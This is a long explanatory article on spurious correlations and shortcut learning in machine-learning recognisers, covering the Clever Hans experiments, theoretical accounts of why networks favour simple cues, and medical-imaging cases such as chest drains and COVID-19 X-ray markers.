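# Spurious correlations in learned recognisers, and how to tell a meaningful event from a coincidence

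## What is a spurious correlation, and when does a recogniser mistake one for an event?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a feature of the data and the right answer that does not come from the thing the answer is about. A program that learns from examples can pick up such an association, do well on familiar tests and fail when the association is absent. Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, is also named after the horse.

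Hans was a horse in Berlin whose owner, the former mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him without charge. Hans answered questions by tapping with his right forefoot. Asked for the sum of two fifths and one half, he tapped nine and then ten. He also appeared to read German, tell the time and know the calendar. Many people suspected fraud, and in September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for deliberate signals and found none. The zoologist Schillings was sceptical at first but was convinced after he questioned Hans himself and got correct answers.

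Carl Stumpf, a psychologist at the University of Berlin, began a longer investigation that October, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, describes the main control. He gave the horse the same kinds of problem with and without someone present who knew the answer. In the first condition, that person was the questioner. He alternated the two conditions so that tiredness or sulking could not explain the difference. With number cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when no one did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the total.

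So Hans could not add, but it remained unclear what he was responding to, and his admirers had an explanation ready: the horse lost respect for a questioner who did not know the answer, and toyed with him. Pfungst next fitted large blinders. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could. (In 11 further trials the experimenters could not be sure what he had seen. Smaller blinders had given muddier results, because Hans strained to look round them.)

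Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After setting a problem, a questioner leaned slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, the questioner's head jerked slightly and unintentionally upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked for three plus four and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen times. Twenty-six such tests came out the same way. A horse rewarded with bread and carrots for stopping at the right tap can earn them by calculating or by watching the questioner's head, so nobody can tell from the rewards which it is doing.

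### Learning from labelled examples

A learned recogniser is a computer model in much the same position as the horse. Suppose a radio archive wants to find all the applause in its recordings. People listen to thousands of short clips and label each one "applause" or "no applause", without writing down a rule for what applause sounds like. Engineers then take a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and use an algorithm to adjust those numbers until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

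In symbols, let x₁ to x_N be the clips and y₁ to y_N their labels. The model f turns a clip into a prediction, and θ stands for all its adjustable numbers. A loss function ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the label. Training is the search for the θ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

(1/N) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This expression has no term for applause. The algorithm rewards only agreement with the labels, so any way of improving that agreement lowers the loss.

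The finished model is a recogniser, which reports that some event or condition is present. When it runs on a continuous stream, it is a detector and must also get the timing right. *Sound Event Detection* (2021), a tutorial, describes the task as finding when each sound event is active and reporting its class and times. An event here is an occurrence that the users want reported. For example, the archive has to decide whether to include orchestral players tapping their bows on the music stands, because listening to the clips can't settle that. A dropped tray also changes the recording, but it isn't an event if the users don't want it reported.

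A cue is any feature of the input that a model could use to predict the label. Clapping is a cue for the label "applause", but a clip that contains clapping usually contains other cues too, such as a presenter's voice, a cough, the echo of the hall or the hum of the equipment. Labels are often too coarse to separate them. *Audio Event Detection using Weakly Labeled Data* (2016) deals with recordings whose labels indicate only whether an event is present, not when or how often it occurs. Such a label applies to the whole clip, including the cough and the hum.

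### Association, use and meaning

Statistics has an exact way to state that a cue and a label go together. Let Y be the label and A the cue. They are associated if, for some values y and a,

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

The left side is the probability of the label among examples that have the cue, and the right side is its probability among all examples. Suppose the archive has 1,000 labelled clips and 300 contain applause, so P(Y = applause) is 0.30. A low electrical hum is audible in 200 clips, and 150 of those contain applause. The probability of applause among clips with the hum is 0.75, compared with 0.30 overall, so hum and applause are associated.

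*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a method for finding shortcuts in programs that classify text, uses this inequality to define a spurious correlation. On its own, the definition is far too broad, because the sound of clapping also satisfies it, and more strongly than the hum does. The inequality has no term for what a cue means, so that has to be judged separately. In *UNMASK*, this happens before the statistical test, when the researchers ask a language model to propose patterns that the task does not logically require. They then test only those patterns.

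An association in the data also differs from a model's reliance on it, which is usually called a "shortcut". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, including real-world ones. The standard benchmark is normally a held-out test set, which engineers set aside at random before training from the same collection as the training data.

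Their demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple neural network learned to go by position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and shape. Most people would call shape the intended rule, but the network could not have inferred that from the training pictures.

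Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating three different questions as one: whether the cue is associated with the label in the data, whether the model uses the cue, and whether the cue means anything to the people who rely on the model.

A cue can be associated with a label in the training data without a model relying on it. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, some pairs are labelled as contradictions. Ravuru and Srivastava found that the word "never" goes with that label at an odds ratio of 2.86, which means that the odds of a contradiction are nearly three times as high among pairs with the word as among pairs without it. Models trained on the same pairs can still rely on different cues. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models on MNLI, and BERT relied on cues for contradiction that RoBERTa did not. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by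 discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports that classifiers exposed to five planted spurious correlations learned four of them as shortcuts. Whether a model can use a cue also depends on its design. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every place in an image, could not have taken the shortcut by position.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by coincidence or because a third factor drives both variables, rather than because one causes the other. Few machine-learning papers use this definition. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 papers and found causal definitions in 12. The rest judged a correlation by what it did for the model or its users. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it would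 not hold on new data. The other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it could do harm (80) and that a human would not use it (53). A paper could give more than one reason. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what developers or users intended and is seldom a property of the data.

One of their examples shows why this is hard to avoid, even if it may sound less rigorous. A photograph in ImageNet, a standard image collection, is labelled "tench", a kind of fish, and shows a person proudly holding up a catch. The person is a spurious cue for a recogniser of fish but presumably relevant to the angler who had the picture taken, even though the pixels are the same.

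A recogniser mistakes a spurious correlation for an event when a cue is associated with the label, the model uses that cue, and the users did not ask about it. The applause recogniser will report applause in an empty hall with a humming amplifier, and it may miss an ovation recorded on clean equipment. *Spawrious* (2023), which presents a set of test images, reserves the word "harmful" for roughly the empty-hall case, where the cue alone triggers the prediction although the object is missing. Some reliance on context short of that is tolerable, and people rely on context too.

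### Chance, collection and the wrong question

Correlations come to be spurious in different ways, and the applause recogniser can illustrate three of them.

The simplest source of spurious correlation is chance. Suppose the archive had labelled only ten clips, and a cue unrelated to applause, such as a cough, turns up in any given clip with probability one half. The probability that the coughs match all ten labels exactly is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. That is small for any one cue, but a recording contains a vast number of features, and among a thousand unrelated ones, about one will match perfectly by luck. In ten fresh clips from the same archive, the cough will agree with the labels only about half the time. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list this sampling noise among the sources of spurious correlation. Bell and Wang illustrate it with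 an apparent link between the phase of the moon and air quality that a new sample corrected.

The hum, by contrast, is associated with applause because of how people gathered the data. Suppose most of the archive's applause comes from one concert hall with a faulty cable, while most of the clips without applause come from a quiet studio. Ten thousand more clips from the same archive would show the association just as clearly, so a small sample isn't the cause. Held-out clips would show it too, because they come from the same hall and studio. The association would disappear at another archive with other cables.

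Like equipment, a rule about which examples to include can create a spurious correlation. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes a collection restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies attract that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, the horror films in the collection will have unusually high scores. A model that predicts scores from the text of reviews could then treat mentions of ghosts as a sign of quality, even though they may not be one for horror films in general.

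Other correlations hold nearly everywhere but can still lead a recogniser to detect the wrong thing. Audiences that clap often cheer as well, in many halls and countries, so a recogniser that responded to cheering could do respectably on recordings from archives it wasn't trained on. But it would also report applause whenever a football crowd cheered a goal, and miss the polite clapping after a string quartet. Geirhos and colleagues trace many shortcuts to natural relationships of this kind, such as the one between cows and grass. Bell and Wang give the example of the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because the moon's phase governs both. The correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is stable enough that someone could use the brightness to predict the tides fairly well. Whether relying on such a correlation is a fault depends on what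 the users want. For an archive that wants to find moments when an audience showed its approval, a recogniser that responds to cheering would be acceptable.

There is no sharp line between a correlation produced by data collection and one that holds widely. Every correlation fails somewhere, and Bell and Wang observe that it can matter whether the "new" images come from another city or another continent. The distinction still matters in practice, because a cough, a hum and a cheer can all satisfy the same inequality in the archive's original clips, and we cannot tell them apart by the size of the association. Each needs a different test, and a recogniser that passes one test may fail another.

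As a check on von Osten, Schillings and others questioned the horse Hans themselves. In all, Hans responded more or less readily to about forty people. Changing the questioner did not remove the cue, because informed questioners other than von Osten, including Schillings, made the same small movement of the head. Many observers nevertheless took Hans's responses to different people as strong evidence that he could think.

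## Why do learned systems pick up patterns that mean nothing?

Training rewards a recogniser for matching the labels, and sometimes the best way to match them is to use a cue that means nothing. This can happen even with unlimited data and an algorithm that works as intended. An example with two features shows why.

### When the cue is the better predictor

Suppose that in another version of the radio archive, half the clips contain applause, and a recogniser has only two yes-or-no features. One is a true signal, the output of a filter tuned to the sound of clapping. The filter misses some distant clapping and responds to some rain, so it agrees with the label only 90% of the time. The other is the presence of the hum from the faulty cable, which agrees with the label 95% of the time. Each rate is the same for clips with and without applause, and the two features err independently given the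 label.

Let y be +1 for applause and −1 for no applause, and let s (the signal) and c (the cue) be +1 for yes and −1 for no. Bayes' rule gives the odds of applause, and in logarithms the evidence from the two features adds up:

ln [P(y = +1 | s, c) / P(y = −1 | s, c)] = s · ln(0.90/0.10) + c · ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.20s + 2.94c

A classifier with access only to these features makes the fewest errors if it reports applause whenever the sum is positive. When the features disagree, the hum determines the sign of the sum because its weight is 2.94 and the clapping's is 2.20, so the optimal classifier always follows the hum. The clapping changes only the classifier's confidence, which is about 99% when the features agree and 68% when they don't.

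In 1,000 clips, the features will disagree on about 140. The hum is right on 95 of those and the clapping on 45. (Independence matters only for the exact weights. However the errors overlap, the hum is right at least as often as the clapping where they disagree.) The trouble starts when the recogniser moves to an archive where the hum has nothing to do with applause:

| Rule | Accuracy in the original archive | Accuracy where the hum is uninformative |
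|---|---|---|
| Follow the hum (optimal in training) | 95% | 50% |
| Follow the clapping | 90% | 90% |

An algorithm that chose the second rule would have scored five points lower on accuracy, the only measure it had. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models, in which relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on familiar data.

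A recogniser relies less on a cue when it has better evidence of the event. Suppose the archive adds a second filter, equally good and independent of the first, that responds to the rhythm of clapping. When the two filters agree, their combined weight of 4.39 exceeds the hum's, so the hum determines the result only for the 18% of clips on which they disagree. Accuracy is then about 98% in the original archive and 90% where the hum is uninformative.

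### Cues that arise by chance

The hum is a real regularity of the archive. A cough that matches ten labels by luck is not, and a sample ten times as large doesn't rule out such luck. Take 100 labelled clips, half with applause, and a feature that has nothing to do with them, as if someone had tossed a fair coin for each clip. On average it will match 50 labels, with a standard deviation of 5. The probability that it matches at least 65 is

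P(X ≥ 65) = Σ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰, summed over k from 65 to 100, ≈ 0.0018

That is rare for one feature, but among 10,000 such features, about 18 will do it. Ten thousand isn't many, since one second of CD-quality sound contains 44,100 samples per channel.

A model can also combine these lucky features. A majority vote among 17 of them would get roughly 90% of the 100 training clips right, but only about half of any new ones. Statisticians met this problem in fields such as genetics, which often have far more measurements than patients. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows that a variable can correlate strongly with the best combination of four others even when it is independent of all of them. According to *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (2015), even a correlation of 0.92 between a fitted model and the outcome may not be noteworthy in such data. *Are Discoveries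 Spurious?* (2015) proposes working out how large the best chance correlation would be among that many unrelated predictors, and comparing any discovery with that.

Fresh data will remove these cues. The association in a sample is the association in the source plus random error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. The coin-toss features have no association with the labels in the source, so on 100 new clips each of the 18 winners has the same 0.0018 chance as before of matching at least 65 labels. The chance that any of them does so again is about 3%.

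The hum passes this test because it is associated with applause in the archive. The same is true of cues in COVID-19 X-ray collections whose positive and negative images came from separate sources.

### A simple cue beside a perfect signal

The signal in the two-cue example was wrong 10% of the time, but recognisers also rely on backgrounds and other cues when the object's shape always determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that errors in the signal cannot explain those cases. If the signal is perfect, a model can reach the lowest possible error without the other cues, so the explanation has to involve why training produces one model that fits the data rather than another.

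Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. Training starts with small random values for the model's adjustable numbers, called weights. At each step, the algorithm computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small batch of examples for each step. If either of two features would suffice, the one that lowers the loss faster at the start has an advantage, and that is often the simpler one. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

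Testing the claim requires a definition of "simple". *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along a line.

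They also built pictures with two halves. One class had a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and the other had a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the digits were much simpler. To find out which half a trained network used, they replaced one half of each picture with the same half of another picture chosen at random, which broke its link to the label. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they replaced the digits but didn't change when they replaced the photographs, so it had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks.

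In a 2020 study, one synthetic dataset had a simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy and complex features that could each give 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature, which lowered their accuracy even on data like the training data. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs fixed the problem on the study's synthetic datasets. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a 2026 thesis, reports no known generic solution to simplicity bias, although it proposes one that worked on a difficult test case.

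These datasets put a very simple feature next to a complex one, so they probably show the bias at its most extreme. The bias can also help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a training algorithm that learns features at a more even pace, on images of digits with an added pixel that revealed the label. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the more dominant feature, but when the pixel was bright, SGD relied on it and Muon did better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from its "availability", or how easily a network can extract it, and finds that availability can outweigh predictive power.

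### The XOR theorem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow this process mathematically from the first step of training, for a small network and an artificial task. Each input is a list of d numbers, and each number is +1 or −1. The label depends only on the first two:

y = −x₁x₂

The label is therefore +1 when the two numbers differ and −1 when they are the same, which is the exclusive-or function (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, and no weighted sum of the two can reproduce it. The cue is the third number, x₃, which equals the label in most of the training examples and has the opposite sign in the remaining share λ. All the other numbers are set by coin tosses. A network that computed XOR would never be wrong, while one that followed x₃ would be wrong on a share λ of the training data.

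The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU), and the second layer combines the neurons' outputs into a prediction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers, using a new batch of examples at every step. No example is reused, so memorising examples would not improve the network's predictions on later batches.

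In the first phase, the cue wins a race. While the network's outputs are still close to zero, the weight on the cue grows at each step by an amount proportional to

η · (|w| + θ)

where w is the current weight, η is the step size and θ is the size of the starting weights. The part of each neuron that would help to compute XOR can also grow by a fixed percentage per step, but the constant term in its growth is smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100. Both quantities compound, so the early gap is decisive. After a small fraction of the training time, the network's answer is simply x₃ on almost every input.

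In the second phase, the cue hinders learning of the signal. The network now classifies most examples correctly and with growing confidence, so changing the weights hardly changes the loss on these examples. They therefore stop pushing the weights towards XOR, although XOR would fit them too. The examples that contradict the cue still push the weights towards XOR, but there are too few of them to have much effect.

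The main theorem shows that, as d grows, accuracy tends with high probability to 100% on inputs where the cue agrees with the label and to 0% on inputs where the cue contradicts it. This is still true after about as many training examples as the same kind of network would need to learn XOR without the cue. The theorem does not cover training beyond that point.

The result depends on a strong assumption that λ, the share of examples that contradict the cue, is much smaller than 1/log d, so it must shrink towards zero as the input length d grows. The step size, number of neurons, starting weights and batch size must also fall within certain ranges. The analysis of the first phase doesn't need the assumption about λ, so the network learns the cue first even if a constant share of the examples contradicts it.

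Whether the network learns XOR later in that case is still open. LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised calculation for a single neuron. In the calculation, the cue's contribution to the network's output stops growing at

γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

For λ = 0.05 this is 2.94, the same as the log-odds weight of the hum in the two-cue example. At this level, the few contradicting examples push as hard in total as the many agreeing ones. These pushes cancel for the cue but add up for XOR, so XOR keeps growing at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ* and eventually overtakes the cue. The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples contradict the cue and about 0.09 when 1% do, so XOR takes longer to overtake the cue when counterexamples are scarce.

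The simulations only partly fit this picture. In a run with 100 inputs and λ = 0.1, the XOR signal stayed suppressed. With large enough λ, several neurons learned the signal around step 500. The network then split into separate groups of neurons for the signal and the cue, and it did not completely lose the cue. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already reported both effects in experiments, and had found that simpler or stronger cues slow learning of the true signal.

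LaBonte and Muthukumar note that their result covers only two-layer networks, inputs of +1 and −1, new data at every step, and one signal competing with one cue. A second theorem from the same month suggests that the cue's early lead isn't specific to XOR. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a different model of the data and proves that the network learns the spurious feature faster at first if, roughly, the spurious feature's strength times its correlation with the label exceeds the true feature's strength.

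### Skews in the training data

A model can rely on a cue that is no simpler than the signal, although in the XOR example the signal was much harder to learn. Nagarajan and colleagues showed this in 2020 with tasks that ought to be easy. The signal predicts the label perfectly, a straight boundary is enough to use it, and the cue has only two values and is sometimes wrong. Their running example is a classifier of cows and camels, trained on pictures in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand.

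In the simplest version, the signal also has just two values, so there are only four kinds of example. On separable data like this, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary leaves the widest possible gap to the nearest training examples. For these four points, that boundary ignores the background completely. Real data must differ in some way, and Nagarajan and colleagues identify two differences.

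Nagarajan and colleagues call the first one a geometric skew. In experiments on standard image collections, the overall size of the weights needed to separate the classes by a fixed margin grew with the number of examples. They suspect this is because real cows vary and a larger collection contains more rare, hard examples, but they do not claim to have explained it. The max-margin classifier is the one that achieves the margin with the smallest weights. Using shape for every picture takes weights of size ‖w_all‖. A classifier can instead put some weight on the background, which separates the many typical pictures, and use shape for the few cows on sand and camels on grass. Shape then needs only weights of size ‖w_min‖, which is smaller because there are so few of these pictures. This mixture needs smaller weights overall, so the max-margin classifier uses the background.

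Let r be the ratio ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, and let the background have the values +1 and −1. The first theorem puts the weight on the background between two bounds:

1 − 2√r ≤ w_background ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. As the exceptions become rarer, r approaches 0 and the lower bound on the weight approaches 1. With a weight near 1, moving a cow from grass to sand lowers its score by about 2, enough to turn a correct answer with a margin of 1 into an error. If there is no correlation, r is close to 1 and the upper bound forces the weight towards 0.

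The other mechanism, a statistical skew, arises because training stops after a finite time. At first, all examples have about the same loss, so each pushes the weights equally. If the background (coded +1 or −1) matches the label in a fraction p of the examples, the net push on its weight is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. For p = 0.95 that is 0.90. Later steps could correct the mistake, but by then the loss is small and so are the pushes. The second theorem shows that the background's contribution to the output, relative to the signal's, shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand units to a million.

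One experiment isolated this effect in neural networks by using two copies of a set of images. An added cue agreed with the label in one copy but not in the other. The experiment then duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplicates don't change where the examples lie, so there was no geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced one.

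The theorems also show that linear classifiers on these easy tasks don't rely on the cue when neither skew is present. The guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, which Nagarajan and colleagues expect to fail in other ways too.

### Larger models and memorised exceptions

A model that follows a cue gets the contradicting examples wrong, unless it has enough capacity to learn them one by one. Modern networks usually have that capacity. A model is called overparameterised when it is larger than necessary to fit every training example. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how model size affects reliance on cues. They used photographs of celebrities in which blond hair was correlated with being female, and pictures of birds in which water birds mostly appeared against water. During training, they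 gave each combination of label and cue equal total weight, so that each error on a rare combination, such as blond men, counted for more. They then recorded the error on the combination where the model did worst.

On the celebrity photographs, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. As the network widened, average error fell, but worst-group error rose above 60%. On the birds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while every model large enough to fit all the training data had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

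Their explanation is that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. In the two-cue example with 1,000 clips, a large model has to memorise 50 exceptions if it follows the hum and 100 if it follows the clapping. Either way, it fits the training data perfectly, so the loss on rare examples is already close to zero and giving them extra weight makes no difference. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so the extra weight forces it to use the clapping.

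Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with many added noise features, which the models can use to memorise examples. If the cue is much less noisy than the signal and holds for at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a small model under comparable conditions has one below a quarter.

If this explanation is right, throwing away data should also help, because it leaves fewer examples that a model following the signal would have to memorise. The researchers tested this by keeping only 3.4% of the celebrity photographs, with equal numbers from each group. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the photographs.

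Larger models are not always worse. Without the extra weight on rare groups, worst-group error was high at every size. The effect also disappeared in simulations when the groups were balanced. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports the opposite trend, with larger models relying less on the spurious feature for a task of fixed difficulty. The two findings may be compatible. In that experiment, the difficulty came from a complicated boundary between the classes, which a larger model can trace more closely. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, it came from noise, which extra capacity mostly lets a model memorise.

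### Where the accounts agree, and what they leave open

In all these accounts, the trained model relies more on a cue when fewer examples contradict it, whether that scarcity appears as a small λ, a small ‖w_min‖ or a short list of exceptions. The model can also favour a cue that isn't the best predictor. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) combines two of the accounts in a task with a perfect signal. The model used the shortcut wherever it worked and overfitted to the remaining examples, because of the same pull towards a maximum margin that produces the geometric skew. Its training loss was around one billionth, so the algorithm had not got stuck.

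The three accounts differ on what else is necessary for a model to rely on the cue. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's, the cue is simpler. In Sagawa and colleagues', it is less noisy. In Nagarajan and colleagues', it needs neither advantage. The accounts also differ on how quickly longer training helps, if at all. In the statistical skew, longer training helps, but extremely slowly. In the idealised XOR calculation, the signal grows exponentially once the cue has levelled off. In the geometric skew, longer training doesn't help at all, because the classifier that training approaches uses the cue.

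More data may also change the outcome, even from the same source. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as describing the labels as briefly as possible, using a model and a list of corrections to its errors. A model that relies on a simple cue is short but needs many corrections. With few examples, this gives the shortest total description, but the list grows with the data until a more complex and more accurate model gives a shorter one. Neural networks followed the predicted sequence on a partly synthetic test. In the two-cue example, however, more data would never stop the learner from relying on the hum, because the hum is both simple and more accurate than the signal.

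None of these theorems covers a large network trained on ordinary recordings or photographs. Such networks have many layers and are trained repeatedly on the same examples, with many cues present at once, and the proofs generally assume none of these conditions. The basic quantities are also hard to define outside a constructed task. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic images because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still found no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. An engineer at the archive would therefore have no agreed way to calculate whether a hum is "simpler" than clapping for a fifty-layer network, and would have to train the network and test it.

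## What have recognisers in medicine and network security been found to rely on?

Medical researchers have run many such tests, and one of the simplest results is that recognisers for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can rely on the chest drain used to treat it. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often insert a drain to let the air out, and the drain is visible on X-rays, so drains often appear in a hospital's X-rays labelled "pneumothorax". A drain doesn't help to find new cases, because a patient who has one has usually been diagnosed already.

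Jiménez-Sánchez, Skovdal and colleagues, in *Shortcuts in Public Medical Image Datasets*, compared a recogniser's performance with and without drains. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the most common score in this literature. The recogniser gives every X-ray a number, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition gets a higher number than a randomly chosen one without it:

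AUC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ · P(S₊ = S₋)

S₊ and S₋ are the two numbers, and a tie counts as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (The curve in the name plots the share of sick patients that the model flags against the share of healthy patients that it flags by mistake, as the threshold for an alarm moves from strict to lenient.)

The AUC was 0.93 on the baseline set, 0.96 on the set with chest drains and 0.89 on the set without them. This means that when the model compared a positive image with a negative one, it ranked them in the wrong order about 4 times in 100 with drains and 11 times in 100 without. A hospital would most want help with patients who have no drain, since they may not have been treated yet. In the same study, the AUC of a breast cancer model fell from 0.78 to 0.682 when the researchers removed the images that contained text.

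A gap like this doesn't prove that the model responds to the drain, because patients with drains may also be sicker or lie differently for the X-ray. Ruling out these explanations requires changing the suspected cue and leaving the rest of the image alone, as a group at the University of Washington did in its work on COVID-19.

### COVID-19 and the source of the images

In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. They had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what such networks had learned. DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays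 are not suitable* that most groups had published instructions for building their models but not the models themselves. The team therefore trained a representative model and then hundreds of variants.

They assembled two datasets:

| | COVID-19 positive | COVID-19 negative |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | GitHub-COVID: 408 X-rays of 262 patients, from figures in scientific papers and from websites | ChestX-ray14: 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients at one US hospital |
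| Dataset II | BIMCV-COVID-19+: 1,596 X-rays of 1,015 patients at several hospitals around Valencia, Spain | PadChest: 96,270 X-rays of 63,939 patients at one hospital in the same region |

Dataset I was built in the usual way. Dataset II looked safer because both halves came from the same region and the same research team published them. The main model was DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that several of the earlier groups had also used. Each patient's X-rays all went into the same part of the data, so the model couldn't do well on the test images by recognising people it had seen in training.

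Models trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from Dataset I but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images in Dataset II. Models trained on Dataset II also did well on their own dataset and badly on Dataset I, which the researchers had not expected. The two Spanish sources in Dataset II came from the same region but were still not similar enough to prevent this drop.

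DeGrave and colleagues checked the main possible causes of a drop of this kind. They tried an older, simpler network and a logistic regression in case the original network was too large and had learned too much detail, but the gap was no smaller. (They point out that Sagawa and colleagues' finding about model size concerned training with extra weight on rare groups, a method not used here.) They also tested a version with a single label in case predicting 14 other conditions at the same time had hurt the network's performance, but it generalised no better.

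The most serious alternative explanation was that "COVID-19" meant different things in the two datasets. Images in scientific papers probably show visible disease more often than not, whereas the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and might have had normal-looking lungs. A model could then have learned real signs of disease and still failed on the Spanish images. To test this, the researchers relabelled those images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19 in it, but the gap remained.

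To find the cues, they first used saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its estimated influence on the model's output. How far such maps can be trusted is a separate problem. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, the edges of the picture, or the laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the positive and negative sources.

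They then trained a pair of image-translation networks. One made negative X-rays look as if they came from the positive source, and the other did the reverse. Each had to produce images that another network couldn't distinguish from real ones, and passing an image through both translators had to return the original. The translators altered the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease, so the data did contain a real signal. They also added and removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the borders. When the researchers gave the translated images to the COVID-19 classifiers, the classifiers reliably reported the new class. This confirms that the translators had altered most of what the classifiers used, but it doesn't show how much the classifiers relied on real or spurious features, because the translators had altered both together.

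DeGrave and colleagues found that a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays responded to laterality markers, the letters in the corner of the image, which would not change a radiologist's diagnosis. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and, as a control, swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. In one pair, swapping the markers raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. It lowered the positive image's log-odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. The reported p-values imply that only four of the random patches raised the negative image's odds more, and that none lowered the positive image's odds more. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in images from the positive source, and the odds rose roughly 700-fold. These are effects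 on individual images, not averages.

Later work shows how much depends on how the images are collected. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, compared two models of the same design. One learned from COVIDx, a public collection from the project whose earlier data Dataset I was modelled on. The other learned from images taken at Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals in the same months.

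| Training images | AUC on held-out images | AUC on three external collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60, 0.61, 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77, 0.79, 0.75 |

The model with the perfect AUC of 1.00 was nearly useless elsewhere. A chest X-ray may only support an AUC of about 0.78 for this diagnosis, so the perfect score should have made people suspicious.

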